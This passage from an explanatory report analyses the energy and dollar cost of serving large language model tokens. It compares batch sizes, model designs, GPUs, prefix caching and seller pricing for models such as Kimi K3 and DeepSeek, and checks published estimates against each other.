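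Serving software can also cause sudden jumps in energy per token. With 12 requests at once, Niu and colleagues measured 0.323 J per output token for Qwen2.5-7B at an average history of 6,144 tokens, 0.609 J at 10,240 and 0.638 J at 14,336. Reading more history explains some of the rise, but most of the rise occurs between 6,144 and 10,240 tokens. They also found that each step took much longer once sequences passed 8,192 tokens, the point at which their software's default settings stop using a faster way of running the model. Energy measured just below such a threshold can be a poor guide to energy just above it.

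### Active and total parameters

Mixture-of-experts models can use much less energy than dense models of similar total size. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, the dense Qwen 3 32B used 3.56 times as much energy per token as Qwen 3 30B A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but only about 3 billion active. Both models ran the problem-solving task on B200 GPUs, each at the settings that gave it the lowest energy.

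The number of active parameters doesn't determine energy per token alone, though. The same study found that Qwen 3 235B A22B used more energy per token than the 32B model, although it has only 22 billion active parameters. At two bytes each, its 235 billion parameters take up 470 GB, which is more than two B200s can hold. Running it takes more GPUs, and each one adds idle power and has to exchange data with the others.

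The energy saved by using a mixture-of-experts model also varies with batch size. In Verma's table, the dense 32B model used 1.9 times as much energy as the 30B mixture-of-experts model for a single request, 1.3 times as much with 16 requests and 1.4 times as much with 64. With 64 requests, the mixture-of-experts model used twice as much energy as the dense Qwen3-8B, even though Qwen3-8B has more active parameters.

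Uneven sharing of parameters within a batch may explain this. In a dense model, all the requests in a batch use the same parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model sends their tokens to different experts, so a batch of 64 may give some experts only a few tokens each. Two batches of the same size can therefore need different amounts of parameter data, which is why Niu and colleagues leave these models out of their formula. Very large batches give every expert more tokens, which would fit the bigger saving on the B200.

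Software matters here too. Vellaisamy and colleagues used a program that runs each expert's calculation separately. For a single short request, OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters active, used 22.5 J per output token, while the dense Llama-3.2-1B used 2.4 J. Batching 16 requests cut OLMoE's energy per token by a factor of 12.6 and Llama's by 6.3. Verma used the serving program vLLM and found that batching helped the mixture-of-experts model less than the dense ones. The difference in software is the most likely reason the studies disagree about which type of model gains more from batching.

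The design of attention can affect energy per token as much as model size does. Attention layers run several comparisons, called heads, in parallel. In older models every head has its own keys and values, while in most newer ones several heads share a set, which shrinks the KV cache. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues report that Qwen2 1.5B, which shares them, produced an average of 49 output tokens per joule, while OPT 1.3B, an older and slightly smaller model that doesn't, produced 21.

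### Number format

Developers often publish a model's parameters in BF16, a format that takes two bytes per number. FP8 takes one byte, so it halves the memory the parameters need and lets the GPU do more arithmetic per second. It also adds work, because the GPU has to convert numbers between formats. *Where Do the Joules Go?* compares the energy of FP8 and BF16 versions of the same models:

| Requests in the batch | Comparisons in which FP8 used less energy | Median change in energy with FP8 |
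|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0 of 7 | +30% |
| 17 to 64 | 6 of 13 | +1% |
| 65 to 256 | 11 of 12 | −11% |

In small batches the GPU has spare arithmetic capacity, so FP8 adds conversion work without much benefit. In large batches arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and the faster format reduces energy use. One model, Qwen 3 Coder 480B, used more energy in FP8 than in BF16 at every batch size, because at the time vLLM couldn't divide the FP8 version among GPUs in the same way as the BF16 version.

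Studies of busy servers find larger savings. Yang and Armour compared 28 matched pairs on servers with a constant queue of requests. FP8 used less energy in 27 of the pairs and 27% less on average, while test scores changed by a median of 0.15 points out of 100. In the earlier *TokenPowerBench* study, Niu and colleagues measured a saving of about 30% for Llama 3 405B.

But FP8 can also save energy in small batches. *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026) describes tests of small document-reading models on an L4, a much smaller data-centre GPU than the H100. For two models with 4 billion parameters, FP8 cut energy per page by 27% and 32% with one request at a time, but by only 9% and 19% with larger batches, the reverse of the pattern on H100s. One possible reason is that a single request keeps a small card fairly busy, while eight or sixteen requests leave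 a group of H100s mostly idle. If so, the energy difference between formats depends on how busy the GPU is, and the number of requests is only a rough guide to that.

### GPU generation and number of GPUs

Newer GPUs usually do more work per joule. *Where Do the Joules Go?* compares NVIDIA's B200 with the older H100 under the same limit on the delay between tokens. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. The results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more.

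The notable exceptions came when the delay limit was tight. At 50 milliseconds per token, Qwen 3 30B A3B Thinking used less energy on two H100s than on one B200. Together, the H100s were fast enough to handle batches of 128 requests within the limit, while the B200 could handle only 64, and the larger batch more than offset the older hardware's lower efficiency.

Adding GPUs usually increases energy per token. At the same batch size, it did so in every case on B200s and in 93% of cases on H100s, because the GPUs have to communicate and each one has less work to do. Adding GPUs can still save energy when memory limits the batch size. One H100 could run GPT-OSS 120B with only 64 requests at a time. Two could run it with 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%. A single B200 has 180 GB of memory and could already handle 3,072 requests, so a second one only added overhead.

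Memory speed may matter as well as generation. Vellaisamy and colleagues compared the H100 with the H200, a GPU of the same generation with more and faster memory. The H200 used 16% to 39% less energy per output token for dense models, but 22% more for OLMoE in one test with 16 requests. The two machines also had different processors and power limits, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from memory. On the H100, changing only the software to use a more efficient attention program cut Llama-3.2-3B's energy use by 13% for a single request with 512 input tokens, and by 52% for 16 requests with 2,048.

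### Consumer GPUs

People who run a model on their own computer usually send it one request at a time. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) tested small open-weight models this way on an RTX 4060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card. Energy per output token ranged from 0.275 J for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 2.48 J for one with 7 billion. Most of the models were compressed to 4-bit or 8-bit formats.

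Verma's H100 used 4.70 J per token for a single request to a model of similar size, so the gaming card looks more efficient with only one user. The comparison is rough because the models and number formats differ. With 64 requests at once, the H100 used about 25 times less energy per token than the gaming card did with one request. A data centre's advantage in energy per token therefore depends on having enough requests to fill its GPUs.

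### What "energy per token" can say about a model

Energy per token depends on the server and its load as well as on the model. Qwen3-8B, for example, can use 0.1 or 4.70 joules per token on the same GPU.

Comparisons between models are more robust, provided that researchers measure the models under the same conditions. Yang and Armour ran the same set of models on four hardware platforms, from a desktop machine to a server GPU. Total energy ranged from about half to 2.2 times what it was on their reference card, but the ranking of the models barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.99). On each of their three main platforms, energy per output token varied by 3 to 10 times between models, even after they excluded the top and bottom tenth. So if one model uses a third as much energy per token as another on a busy GPU, it will probably also use less on a different busy GPU.

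A ranking of models by energy per token on a busy server may not hold on a quiet one. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that OLMoE used 3.7 times as much energy per output token as Llama-3.1-8B for a single short request. With 16 requests and longer inputs, Llama used 2.2 times as much as OLMoE. Someone choosing between the two would need to know how busy the server will be, because a benchmark of full batches could lead them to the wrong model.

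Energy per token is also not enough to predict how much energy an answer will take, because that depends on how much the model writes. On the gaming card, Zähl and colleagues ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model with thinking off and then on. Energy per output token rose 4%, from 1.87 J to 1.94 J, while energy per prompt rose from 879 J to 3,590 J.

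## What does it cost to serve a token, and how much of that is electricity?

A company that serves a model pays for its GPUs by the hour, whether it owns or rents them. The cost of a token is that hourly cost divided by the number of tokens the GPUs process in an hour:

Cost per million tokens = (hourly cost × 1,000,000) / (3,600 × tokens per second)

The tokens per second have to be what the server handles in practice, which is often far below its maximum. Utilisation is the ratio between the two, and it gives a shorter version of the formula:

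Cost per million tokens = cost at full load / utilisation

The rent on a server is the same whether it is busy or idle, so a server at 25% utilisation costs four times as much per token as a full one. Energy per token also rises at low utilisation, but by a smaller factor, because an idle GPU draws less power than a busy one.

### One GPU at full load and at low load

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how far the cost moves. Patil is an engineer at the US insurer GEICO but did this research independently. The tests used an H100 costing $6.98 an hour on Microsoft's cloud, and every request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens. For an FP8 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the formula gives:

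- At full load (9,271 output tokens per second): $6.98 × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × 9,271) = $0.21 per million output tokens
- At one request per second (about 255 output tokens per second): $6.98 × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × 255) = $7.60 per million output tokens

The same model on the same GPU costs 36 times as much per token at low load. Patil's article for GEICO's website, *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, also mentions a range of more than 70 times, but across different models, one of them on two GPUs.

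At one request per second, the server produces about 255 tokens per second because nobody is asking for more. Any model that can keep up has the same output, so Llama 3.1 8B, a quite different model, also costs $7.60. Patil's results for Llama in FP16, another two-byte number format, show how the cost falls as traffic grows:

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Multiple of full-load cost | Median wait for the first token |
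|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 24.4 | 0.04 s |
| 5 | $1.54 | 5.0 | 0.04 s |
| 10 | $0.79 | 2.5 | 0.05 s |
| 25 | $0.37 | 1.2 | 0.11 s |
| 50 | $0.32 | 1.0 | 0.42 s |
| 100 | $0.31 | 1.0 | 2.56 s |

Most of the saving comes before 25 requests per second. Beyond that, users wait much longer and the cost hardly changes. Patil also calculated the cheapest load at which 99% of requests would get their first token within 0.3 seconds and later tokens at no more than 0.05 seconds each. Across six combinations of model and number format, meeting these limits cost 1.13 to 1.91 times as much per token as running at full load.

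The pattern held when Patil changed the test. Prompts of varied lengths widened the spread for Qwen to a factor of 48. Reusing cached input cut the cost by 20% to 22% near full load but made no difference at low load, where the GPU was already idle between requests. On the older and cheaper A100, the spread was a factor of 7 to 11.

The dollar amounts are less certain than the ratios. The $6.98 is half the price of a machine with two H100s, so the cost doubles if nobody uses the other GPU. Patil divides the cost by output tokens only. These requests have two input tokens for every output token, so the full-load cost of $0.21 per million output tokens is about $0.07 per million input and output tokens combined.

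### Wickham's energy estimate for Kimi K3

Hadley Wickham, who develops data-science software, estimated the electricity behind a much larger model. Wickham (2026), in *What’s the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, imagines Kimi K3 running on a server with eight of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs:

1. Eight GPUs at 1.4 kW each draw 11.2 kW, and the processors, networking and storage add 1.5 kW, for a total of 12.7 kW.
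2. A PUE of 1.25 raises this to 15.9 kW for the whole facility.
3. Each GPU processes about 6,000 tokens per second, so the server can process about 124 billion tokens in a 30-day month.
4. At 75% load, it processes 93 billion.
5. Running below full load adds 10%, which raises the power to 17.5 kW, or 12,600 kWh over the month.
6. Dividing 12,600 kWh by 93 billion tokens gives about 0.14 kWh per million tokens, counting new input, cached input and output.

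Step 5 mistakenly has the server drawing 10% more power at 75% load than at full load. The 10% comes from Wickham's assumption that an idle GPU draws about 30% of its full power. At a load of *u*, power is then 0.3 + 0.7*u* of the maximum, and energy per token is (0.3 + 0.7*u*)/*u* times its full-load value. At 75% load, that is 0.825/0.75 = 1.10, so the 10% is an increase in energy *per token* and already reflects the smaller number of tokens. Wickham applies it to the power and then also divides by the smaller number of tokens, which counts the effect of the lower load twice.

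The corrected power is 0.825 × 15.9 = 13.1 kW. That comes to about 9,400 kWh a month, or 0.10 kWh per million tokens, so the original figure is a third too high.

SemiAnalysis's data support Wickham's figure of 15.9 kW, or 1.98 kW per GPU. For an earlier Kimi model, SemiAnalysis lists throughput per chip and per megawatt, which together imply 1.90 kW for each B300, a GPU of the same generation as the GB300. Both per-GPU figures are closer to the power a facility has to provide than to measured draw, so the true energy use could be lower.

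The throughput is much less certain. It comes from SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, which reports 6,083 tokens per second per GPU in a test that replays coding-agent sessions. Servers can reuse most of the input in these sessions, and the total counts reused tokens the same as any others. The cloud company Lambda ran Kimi K3 on 16 B200 GPUs with 32 requests at a time, each with 8,192 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens. It measured a total of 1,492 tokens per second, about 93 per GPU. At that speed, a GPU drawing 1 kW would use about 3 kWh per million tokens, 30 times the corrected estimate.

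Lambda's GPUs were older and its batch was small, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of caching. Even so, Wickham's number applies only to busy servers working for agents. The research group Epoch AI also found that serving speed depends heavily on the workload. It estimated that all the world's AI chips could serve a model like Kimi K2.6 at 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on the length of the requests.

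### Electricity's share of the price

Wickham pays an average of $0.69 per million tokens for Kimi K3, with about 92% of the input cached. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), industrial customers paid an average of 9.64 cents per kWh in August 2026 and commercial customers paid 14.47 cents. At those rates, 0.10 kWh of electricity costs between 1.0 and 1.5 cents, which is 1.4% to 2.1% of $0.69. Wickham's uncorrected energy figure would raise the share to only between 2% and 3%.

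Wickham's claim that "electricity is the primary marginal cost of serving a token" needs some care, because marginal cost, the cost of serving one more token, depends on whether the server has room for it.

The claim is right if the server is already running and has spare capacity. The company has already paid for the chips and the building, so an extra token adds little cost besides electricity. It also adds less electricity than the average per token, because the GPU would draw 30% of its power anyway. On Wickham's assumptions, a million extra tokens use about 0.064 kWh, which costs about 0.6 cents at the industrial price.

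If the server is full, the company needs another one, and then the cost of an extra token includes the hardware. Wickham estimates that cost too. In a companion post, Wickham (2026), in *How much do tokens really cost?*, puts the cost of the same server at about $23,000 a month. The table combines that with the corrected energy figures and the EIA's industrial price:

| Utilisation | Total cost per million tokens | Energy per million tokens | Electricity cost per million tokens | Electricity as a share of total cost |
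|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.18 | 0.092 kWh | 0.9 cents | 4.8% |
| 75% | $0.25 | 0.101 kWh | 1.0 cents | 4.0% |
| 50% | $0.37 | 0.119 kWh | 1.2 cents | 3.1% |
| 25% | $0.74 | 0.175 kWh | 1.7 cents | 2.3% |

Reducing the server's load from 100% to 25% quadruples the cost per token but less than doubles the energy per token. At 25% load, Wickham would pay more per token to run the server than to buy from a seller.

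Wickham uses the marginal-cost claim to estimate the energy use of closed models, assuming that a model with ten times the price uses about ten times the energy. Electricity is too small a part of the price to support that. A better argument is that a model needing ten times as much GPU time needs ten times as much hardware and electricity, but this works only if sellers have similar hardware, utilisation and profit margins. The assumption matters a good deal for Wickham's total, because Kimi K3 accounts for only $645 of the $5,871 spent over about six months. For Kimi K3 alone, the corrected estimate is about 94 kWh for 934 million tokens, which requires no assumptions about other models.

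### What the rest of the money pays for

Wickham's monthly bill for the server breaks down as follows. The last column compares each item with the $0.69 price:

| Item | Per month | Per million tokens at 75% load | Share of $0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan for the $550,000 server (three years at 8%) | $17,000 | 18.2 cents | 26% |
| Space in a data centre | $3,750 | 4.0 cents | 6% |
| Electricity | $700 | 0.8 cents | 1% |
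| Bandwidth | $600 | 0.6 cents | 1% |
| Smaller items | about $950 | 1.0 cents | 1% |
| Total | $23,000 | 24.6 cents | 36% |
| Left over | | 44.4 cents | 64% |

The server accounts for nearly three quarters of the cost. Idle capacity, which has no row of its own, accounts for about 6 of the 24.6 cents, because the same server at full load would cost 18.5 cents per million tokens. The 44 cents left over would have to cover staff, model development, any profit, and idle time beyond the 25% that Wickham allows for.

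Some of these numbers are uncertain. Wickham worked them out with help from Anthropic's Claude and says that public figures for data-centre rents are hard to find. The $700 for electricity implies a price of about 7.4 cents per kWh, below the industrial average. Selling the server after three years might bring in $150,000, or about $4,000 a month, which would lower the cost to roughly 20 cents per million tokens.

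The seller's margin also depends on the mix of tokens. Wickham's companion post assumes 20 input tokens for every output token, with 95% of the input cached. At Moonshot's list prices, that mix sells for $1.13 per million tokens, 4.6 times the estimated cost of serving. The 42-call session described earlier has a far smaller share of output tokens, so at the same list prices it averages only $0.49 per million. The margin could therefore be much thinner on long agent sessions, although Wickham's estimate doesn't show how throughput would change with the mix.

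SemiAnalysis estimates that a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company) pays $2.26 an hour to own and run one B300, which comes to $0.10 per million tokens at 6,083 tokens per second. Wickham's estimate is higher, at $0.25, because the monthly bill works out at about $4.00 per GPU-hour and because Wickham assumes 75% utilisation, while SemiAnalysis assumes that the GPU always runs at its benchmark speed. At 1.90 kW and the industrial price, electricity costs about 18 cents an hour, or 8% of SemiAnalysis's $2.26, which is a larger share than in Wickham's estimate.

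The cost also depends on the speed the seller promises each user. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of serving Kimi K3 on the B300 at $0.08 per million tokens when each user gets 30 tokens per second, and at $0.31 when each gets 200. The choice of GPU has a similar effect. In SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*, the cost at 50 tokens per second per user ranges from $0.08 on the GB300 in a 72-GPU rack to $0.26 on AMD's MI355X.

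Some hardware comparisons mostly reflect how heavily each GPU was loaded. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B300 vs H200 Performance per Dollar* lists $0.11 per million tokens for the B300 and $4.85 for the H200, an older GPU that costs about half as much per hour. But the H200 was handling about one request at a time and the B300 about ten, so much of the gap comes from the low-load effect that Patil measured.

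*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a company that sells data on GPU rental prices, estimates the cost of serving two smaller open-weight models, Llama-2-70B and GPT-OSS 120B, on four types of rented GPU. At full use, the cost is $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens. The base case mostly uses the throughput of servers that have to answer requests promptly, and its cost is $0.29 to $0.98, which is 2.4 to 3.1 times the full-use cost for each combination of model and GPU.

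Those figures cover only GPU rent, not staff or profit. Ornn also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its business depends on an active rental market. The paper argues that demand for open-weight models will keep older GPUs valuable, a conclusion that the owners of those GPUs would welcome. The paper's most striking result, that the old A100 can serve GPT-OSS 120B more cheaply than the newer H100, combines measurements from different software setups. The gap between full use and the base case is more dependable because it agrees with what Patil and Wickham found about idle capacity.

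### Different prices for the same weights

The many companies selling access to Kimi K3 show how much prices can differ when the model stays the same. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes users' requests to competing sellers. In late November 2026, OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page for Kimi K3 listed 28 offers from 19 sellers:

| Price per million tokens | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
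| New input | $0.153 | $4.50 | 29 |
| Cached input | $0.13 | $0.50 | 3.8 |
| Output | $9.50 | $22.50 | 2.4 |

The 29-fold price range for new input has little effect on an agent's bill, because agents send so little new input. The 42-call session would cost 36 cents at Moonshot's list prices and between 16 and 54 cents across the sellers on OpenRouter. At the corrected energy estimate, electricity for the session costs about 0.7 cents, so the gap between the cheapest and most expensive sellers is more than 50 times the electricity cost.

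Many of these prices look like adjustments to Moonshot's price list. Ten of the 28 offers match it exactly, at $3.00 for new input, $0.30 for cached input and $15.00 for output. One offer is 5% below it on all three prices, another is 10% above, and three are 50% above. Companies with different hardware are unlikely to have the same costs to the cent. The matching prices are therefore evidence that price is not an accurate measure of cost for the sellers who charge them, although Wickham takes competition among sellers as evidence that token prices measure cost fairly accurately.

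Some of the price differences reflect the resources used. Several of the more expensive offers are labeled "fast", and SemiAnalysis's numbers show that faster service costs more. But the ten offers at Moonshot's exact prices range from 36 to 150 tokens per second, so buyers can get very different speeds for the same price. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a listing from early October, also shows that some sellers use a four-bit number format and others use FP8, with no clear link between format and price.

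Prices also change quickly. On that October list, the seller Wafer charged $0.70 for new input, $0.45 for cached input and $15.00 for output. By 3 November, Wickham found it charging $0.28, $0.13 and $9.60. The blended price for Wickham's assumed mix roughly halved, from $1.15 to $0.59. The price change alone can't show whether Wafer's energy use also fell, though better software might have reduced it.

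*OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) recorded the price of every paid model on OpenRouter each day for 90 days and found 732 changes, 709 of them on open-weight models, with a median size of 21%. Four in ten changes returned a model to an earlier price. The energy needed to run a fixed set of weights would hardly rise and fall like that, so competition and promotions are a more likely explanation.

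Moonshot has also cut its own price without shrinking the model. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists it at $2.00 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $10.00 for output, a third less than K3 for each type of token. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), from the GPU rental company Spheron, reports that the files for each model take up 1.56 terabytes. Two models of the same size and design should use about the same energy per token on the same server, but estimating energy from price would suggest that the newer model uses a third less.

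## Do prices for new input, cached input and output follow the energy they use?

Electricity is only 1% to 2% of what Wickham pays for Kimi K3, so a single price is poor evidence of energy use, though the ratios between prices could still be informative. Moonshot charges 50 times as much for a K3 output token as for a cached input token, and an output token keeps a GPU busy for much longer. Whether the energy differs by a similar ratio depends mostly on how many requests the server runs together.

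### How prefix caching works

Engineers call the reuse of a KV cache between calls prefix caching. A new call goes through four steps:

1. The server compares the new input with stored text, starting at the first token and working through it in fixed-size blocks. It stops at the first block that differs.
2. It finds the stored keys and values for the matching blocks and copies them to the GPU if they are somewhere else.
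3. It runs prefill on everything after the match.
4. It produces the output, reading the keys and values of old and new tokens alike, and stores the new ones for the next call.

The match has to start at the first token because, after the first layer of the network, attention makes a token's key and value depend on all the tokens before it. Changing one word near the start therefore changes the keys and values of all the tokens after it, even if the rest of the text is identical.

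This makes caches easy to break by accident. Moonshot AI's *Use Context Caching Feature of Kimi API* advises developers to put fixed material such as instructions at the front and to keep timestamps and random IDs out of it. An agent that writes the current time at the top of its instructions would miss the cache on every call. An agent that deletes old tool results to shorten its history would lose the cache for everything after the first deletion.

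A request can miss the cache even when it repeats earlier text. K3's cache lasts five minutes by default and can expire between calls, though each hit restarts the five minutes. Organisations don't share caches, so two companies that send the same document each pay for prefill. Text that doesn't fill a whole block always counts as new input. *Cached tokens drop when tool has interleaved thinking*, a thread on Moonshot's developer forum, explains that load balancing may send a follow-up call to a cluster that doesn't hold its cache. Developers can reduce these misses by attaching the same session key to every call.

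A cache hit saves the prefill arithmetic for the matching tokens, but it still uses resources in three ways. The first is memory. Niu and colleagues give a figure of 57 kilobytes per token for Qwen2.5-7B, so the cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes up 5.7 GB that could otherwise hold other requests for as long as the server keeps it.

Moving the data also adds to the cost, since a busy service can't keep every conversation on the GPU that will need it next. SemiAnalysis found that results in AgentX, its test that replays coding-agent sessions, depend on how fast machines pass keys and values to each other and how much cache they can hold, as well as on chip speed.

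The last use of energy is reading the cached text during decode. By Niu and colleagues' fitted formula, generating a 150-token reply over 24,000 tokens of history means reading about 205 GB, which takes about 37 J for Qwen2.5-7B. If the history had missed the cache, these reads would take the same 37 J, and prefill would use additional energy.

### What sellers charge for each type of token

K3's rates come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* (2026). For comparison, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed rates for the open-weight V4 Pro in September 2026, and Yotta Labs (2026), a company that hosts open-weight models, lists DeepSeek's rates for the newer V4.1 Flash:

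| Price per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output | New ÷ cached | Output ÷ new | Output ÷ cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | 50 | 4 | 200 |

The three models differ much more in their cache discounts than in their ratios of output price to new input price. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) gives the same 50-to-1 discount in yuan, so rounding in the dollar prices doesn't explain it.

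DeepSeek charges twice as much during certain weekday peak hours as it does the rest of the time. The energy per token certainly doesn't double at those hours, and it probably falls, because fuller servers use less energy per token. Kimi similarly sells K3 at 60% of the standard price to customers who don't need an immediate answer.

Moonshot also charges for how long it stores text. Writing K3 input to the cache costs $3.00 per million tokens for a five-minute lifetime, the same as ordinary new input, and $6.00 for an hour. The prefill is identical in both cases, so the extra $3.00 pays for keeping the data. Reading the cached text later costs $0.30 per million tokens instead of $3.00, so Moonshot AI calculates that the longer lifetime saves money if the agent reuses the text at least twice within the hour, at intervals of more than five minutes.

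Some price changes do follow changes in hardware demands. When DeepSeek replaced V4 Flash with V4.1 Flash, it cut the off-peak price of cached input by 57%, of new input by 32% and of output by 9%. DeepSeek (2026) reports that the new model's KV cache needs a quarter of the GPU memory and an eighth of the SSD storage, and that the model uses fewer active parameters for input than for output. So the price fell most for the tokens whose hardware demands had shrunk most. But a month earlier, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, the company had quadrupled its prices, an increase that is hard to explain by physical costs.

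### What coding agents send, and what it costs

Price ratios matter in proportion to how many tokens of each type an agent uses. The 42-call session described earlier was an illustration with round numbers. Three sets of real records are available for comparison:

- Wickham's own use of K3 over about six months.
- A single K3 coding session of 115 requests, described in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which the author pointed at K3 instead of Claude.
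- The average run of a single coding agent measured by Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live the Librarian!*, using Qwen3.6-27B, a dense open-weight model.

The last column prices each mix at K3's list rates:

| | New input | Cached input | Output | Input-to-output ratio | Output's share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42-call illustration | 18,200 | 703,150 | 6,300 | 114 | 26% |
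| Wickham's K3 use | 75.3M | 852M | 7.0M | 132 | 18% |
| Claude Code session | 0.69M | 12.95M | 82,307 | 166 | 17% |
| Cho and colleagues' single agent | 0.10M | 2.59M | 15,400 | 175 | 18% |

The real token mixes have two to four times as much new input per output token as the illustration. They are also similar to each other, with 92% to 96% of input coming from the cache and output making up about a sixth of the bill. At list prices, the Claude Code session would cost $7.19, and the author paid $7.18. Wickham's tokens would cost $587 at list prices, but Wickham paid $645.

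Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They ran eight models, some open-weight, as coding agents four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Input accounted for most of the cost, even with caching.

They then looked more closely at one closed model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and divided its runs into five phases: setup, exploring the code, fixing it, testing and closing out. Cached input was the largest category in every phase, in both tokens and dollars. Each cached token is very cheap, but the agent sends so many that they cost more in total than the output. In one run they traced call by call, the charge for cached input rose steadily as the history grew. The cost jumped suddenly when the agent opened a new file, ran tests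 or wrote a long script.

The researchers' printed cost formula for OpenAI's GPT-5 mistakenly prices cached input at 20% of the price of new input, although the prices quoted beside it imply 10%. If they used the formula as printed, their cached-input costs for GPT-5 are twice what they should be. The phase-by-phase result for Claude doesn't depend on that formula.

### Measuring the energy of each type of token

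Cho and colleagues measured energy instead of dollars. They ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified with two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters. For every model call they read the GPU's energy counter at the start and the end and subtracted idle power. They then fitted this equation to the calls:

Energy of a call = α + β_new × (new input tokens) + β_cached × (cached input tokens) + β_output × (output tokens)

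The method, linear regression, finds the values of α and the three β coefficients that bring the equation closest to the measurements. Each β estimates how many extra joules go with one more token of that type. The data are extensive, with about 179,000 calls for the 27B model alone. The coefficients, in thousandths of a joule (mJ) per token, are:

| Model and GPU | New input | Cached input | Output | Output ÷ new | Output ÷ cached |
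|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B-A3B on A100 | 30.5 | 1.36 | 967 | 32 | 711 |
| 35B-A3B on B200 | 6.4 | 0.54 | 660 | 103 | 1,222 |
| 27B on B200 | 34.0 | 2.04 | 3,512 | 103 | 1,722 |

Cho and colleagues describe the gap as 30 to 1,000 times, but the largest ratio in their table is about 1,700. The fit explains 98% to 99% of the variation in energy between calls, and the three token counts barely overlap as predictors, so the regression can easily separate their effects.

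A cached token takes 4% to 8% as much energy as a new one, so K3's cache price, at 10% of its price for new input, is a reasonable match. DeepSeek's cache prices, at 2% to 3%, are lower than the energy use would justify. Output prices match energy use much less closely. An output token costs 3 to 5 times as much as a new input token on the price lists but used 32 to 103 times as much energy in these tests.

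The coefficient for cached input is an average for these agents, and it would be higher for agents that write longer replies. The calls behind the 27B figure averaged about 210 output tokens each. The calls in the Claude Code session averaged about 716, so a cached token there would use about 3.4 times as much energy on the same model and GPU.

The researchers also compared the single agent with two multi-agent systems, in which a coordinating agent hands parts of the job to others. HyperAgent has separate agents for finding code, editing it and running tests. BOAD has one for analysing the bug report and one for finding code. For the 27B model, the averages per task were:

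| | New input | Cached input | Output | All tokens | Bill at K3's rates | Measured GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.10M | 2.59M | 15,400 | 2.71M | $1.31 | 57 kJ |
| HyperAgent | 0.21M | 1.35M | 35,400 | 1.59M | $1.57 | 122 kJ |
| BOAD | 0.21M | 3.07M | 24,300 | 3.30M | $1.92 | 89 kJ |

HyperAgent used the most energy, although it used the fewest tokens, while BOAD used the most tokens and would have cost the most. The single agent cost the least and used the least energy, despite using 70% more tokens than HyperAgent. Cho and colleagues attribute much of the extra output to agents repeatedly looking up the same code and copying it into their reports to each other. They propose a shared search agent to prevent this.

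### One task as a bill and as energy

The single agent's average run shows how much accounting by price can differ from accounting by energy. The bills below use K3's list prices and V4.1 Flash's off-peak prices, and the energy figures use the coefficients for Qwen3.6-27B on a B200. The comparison is only illustrative, because nobody has published such coefficients for K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, almost four times as many as the 27B model.

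| | Tokens | Bill at K3's prices | Bill at V4.1 Flash's prices | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 100,000 | $0.30 (23%) | $0.015 (47%) | 3.4 kJ (5%) |
| Cached input | 2,590,000 | $0.78 (59%) | $0.008 (24%) | 5.3 kJ (8%) |
| Output | 15,400 | $0.23 (18%) | $0.009 (29%) | 54.1 kJ (86%) |
| Total | 2,705,400 | $1.31 | $0.032 | 62.8 kJ |

At K3's prices, output is 18% of the bill but 86% of the energy, and cached input is 59% of the bill but 8% of the energy. Cached input is the largest part of the bill at K3's prices but the smallest at V4.1 Flash's.

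### Checking the energy figures

The energy total in that table is too high. The coefficients give 62.8 kJ for the average run, 9% more than the 57.5 kJ the GPU's counter recorded. The overestimate is 10% for HyperAgent and 11% for BOAD. For 35B-A3B on the same GPU, it is 26% to 36%.

Cho and colleagues leave the constant α out of their published table. A regression of this kind reproduces the average of its data exactly, so if they fitted the same runs that they averaged, α must be negative. For the 27B model it would be about −77 J per call. That conflicts with their description of α as a fixed overhead for each call, which can't be negative.

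A likely reason is that the equation only adds terms, while the energy of reading the cache depends on output length multiplied by context length, which a sum can only approximate. The regression counts the energy of reading the cache in both the output and cached-input coefficients, and the negative constant cancels the double counting. For the 27B model, this would explain about half of the −77 J.

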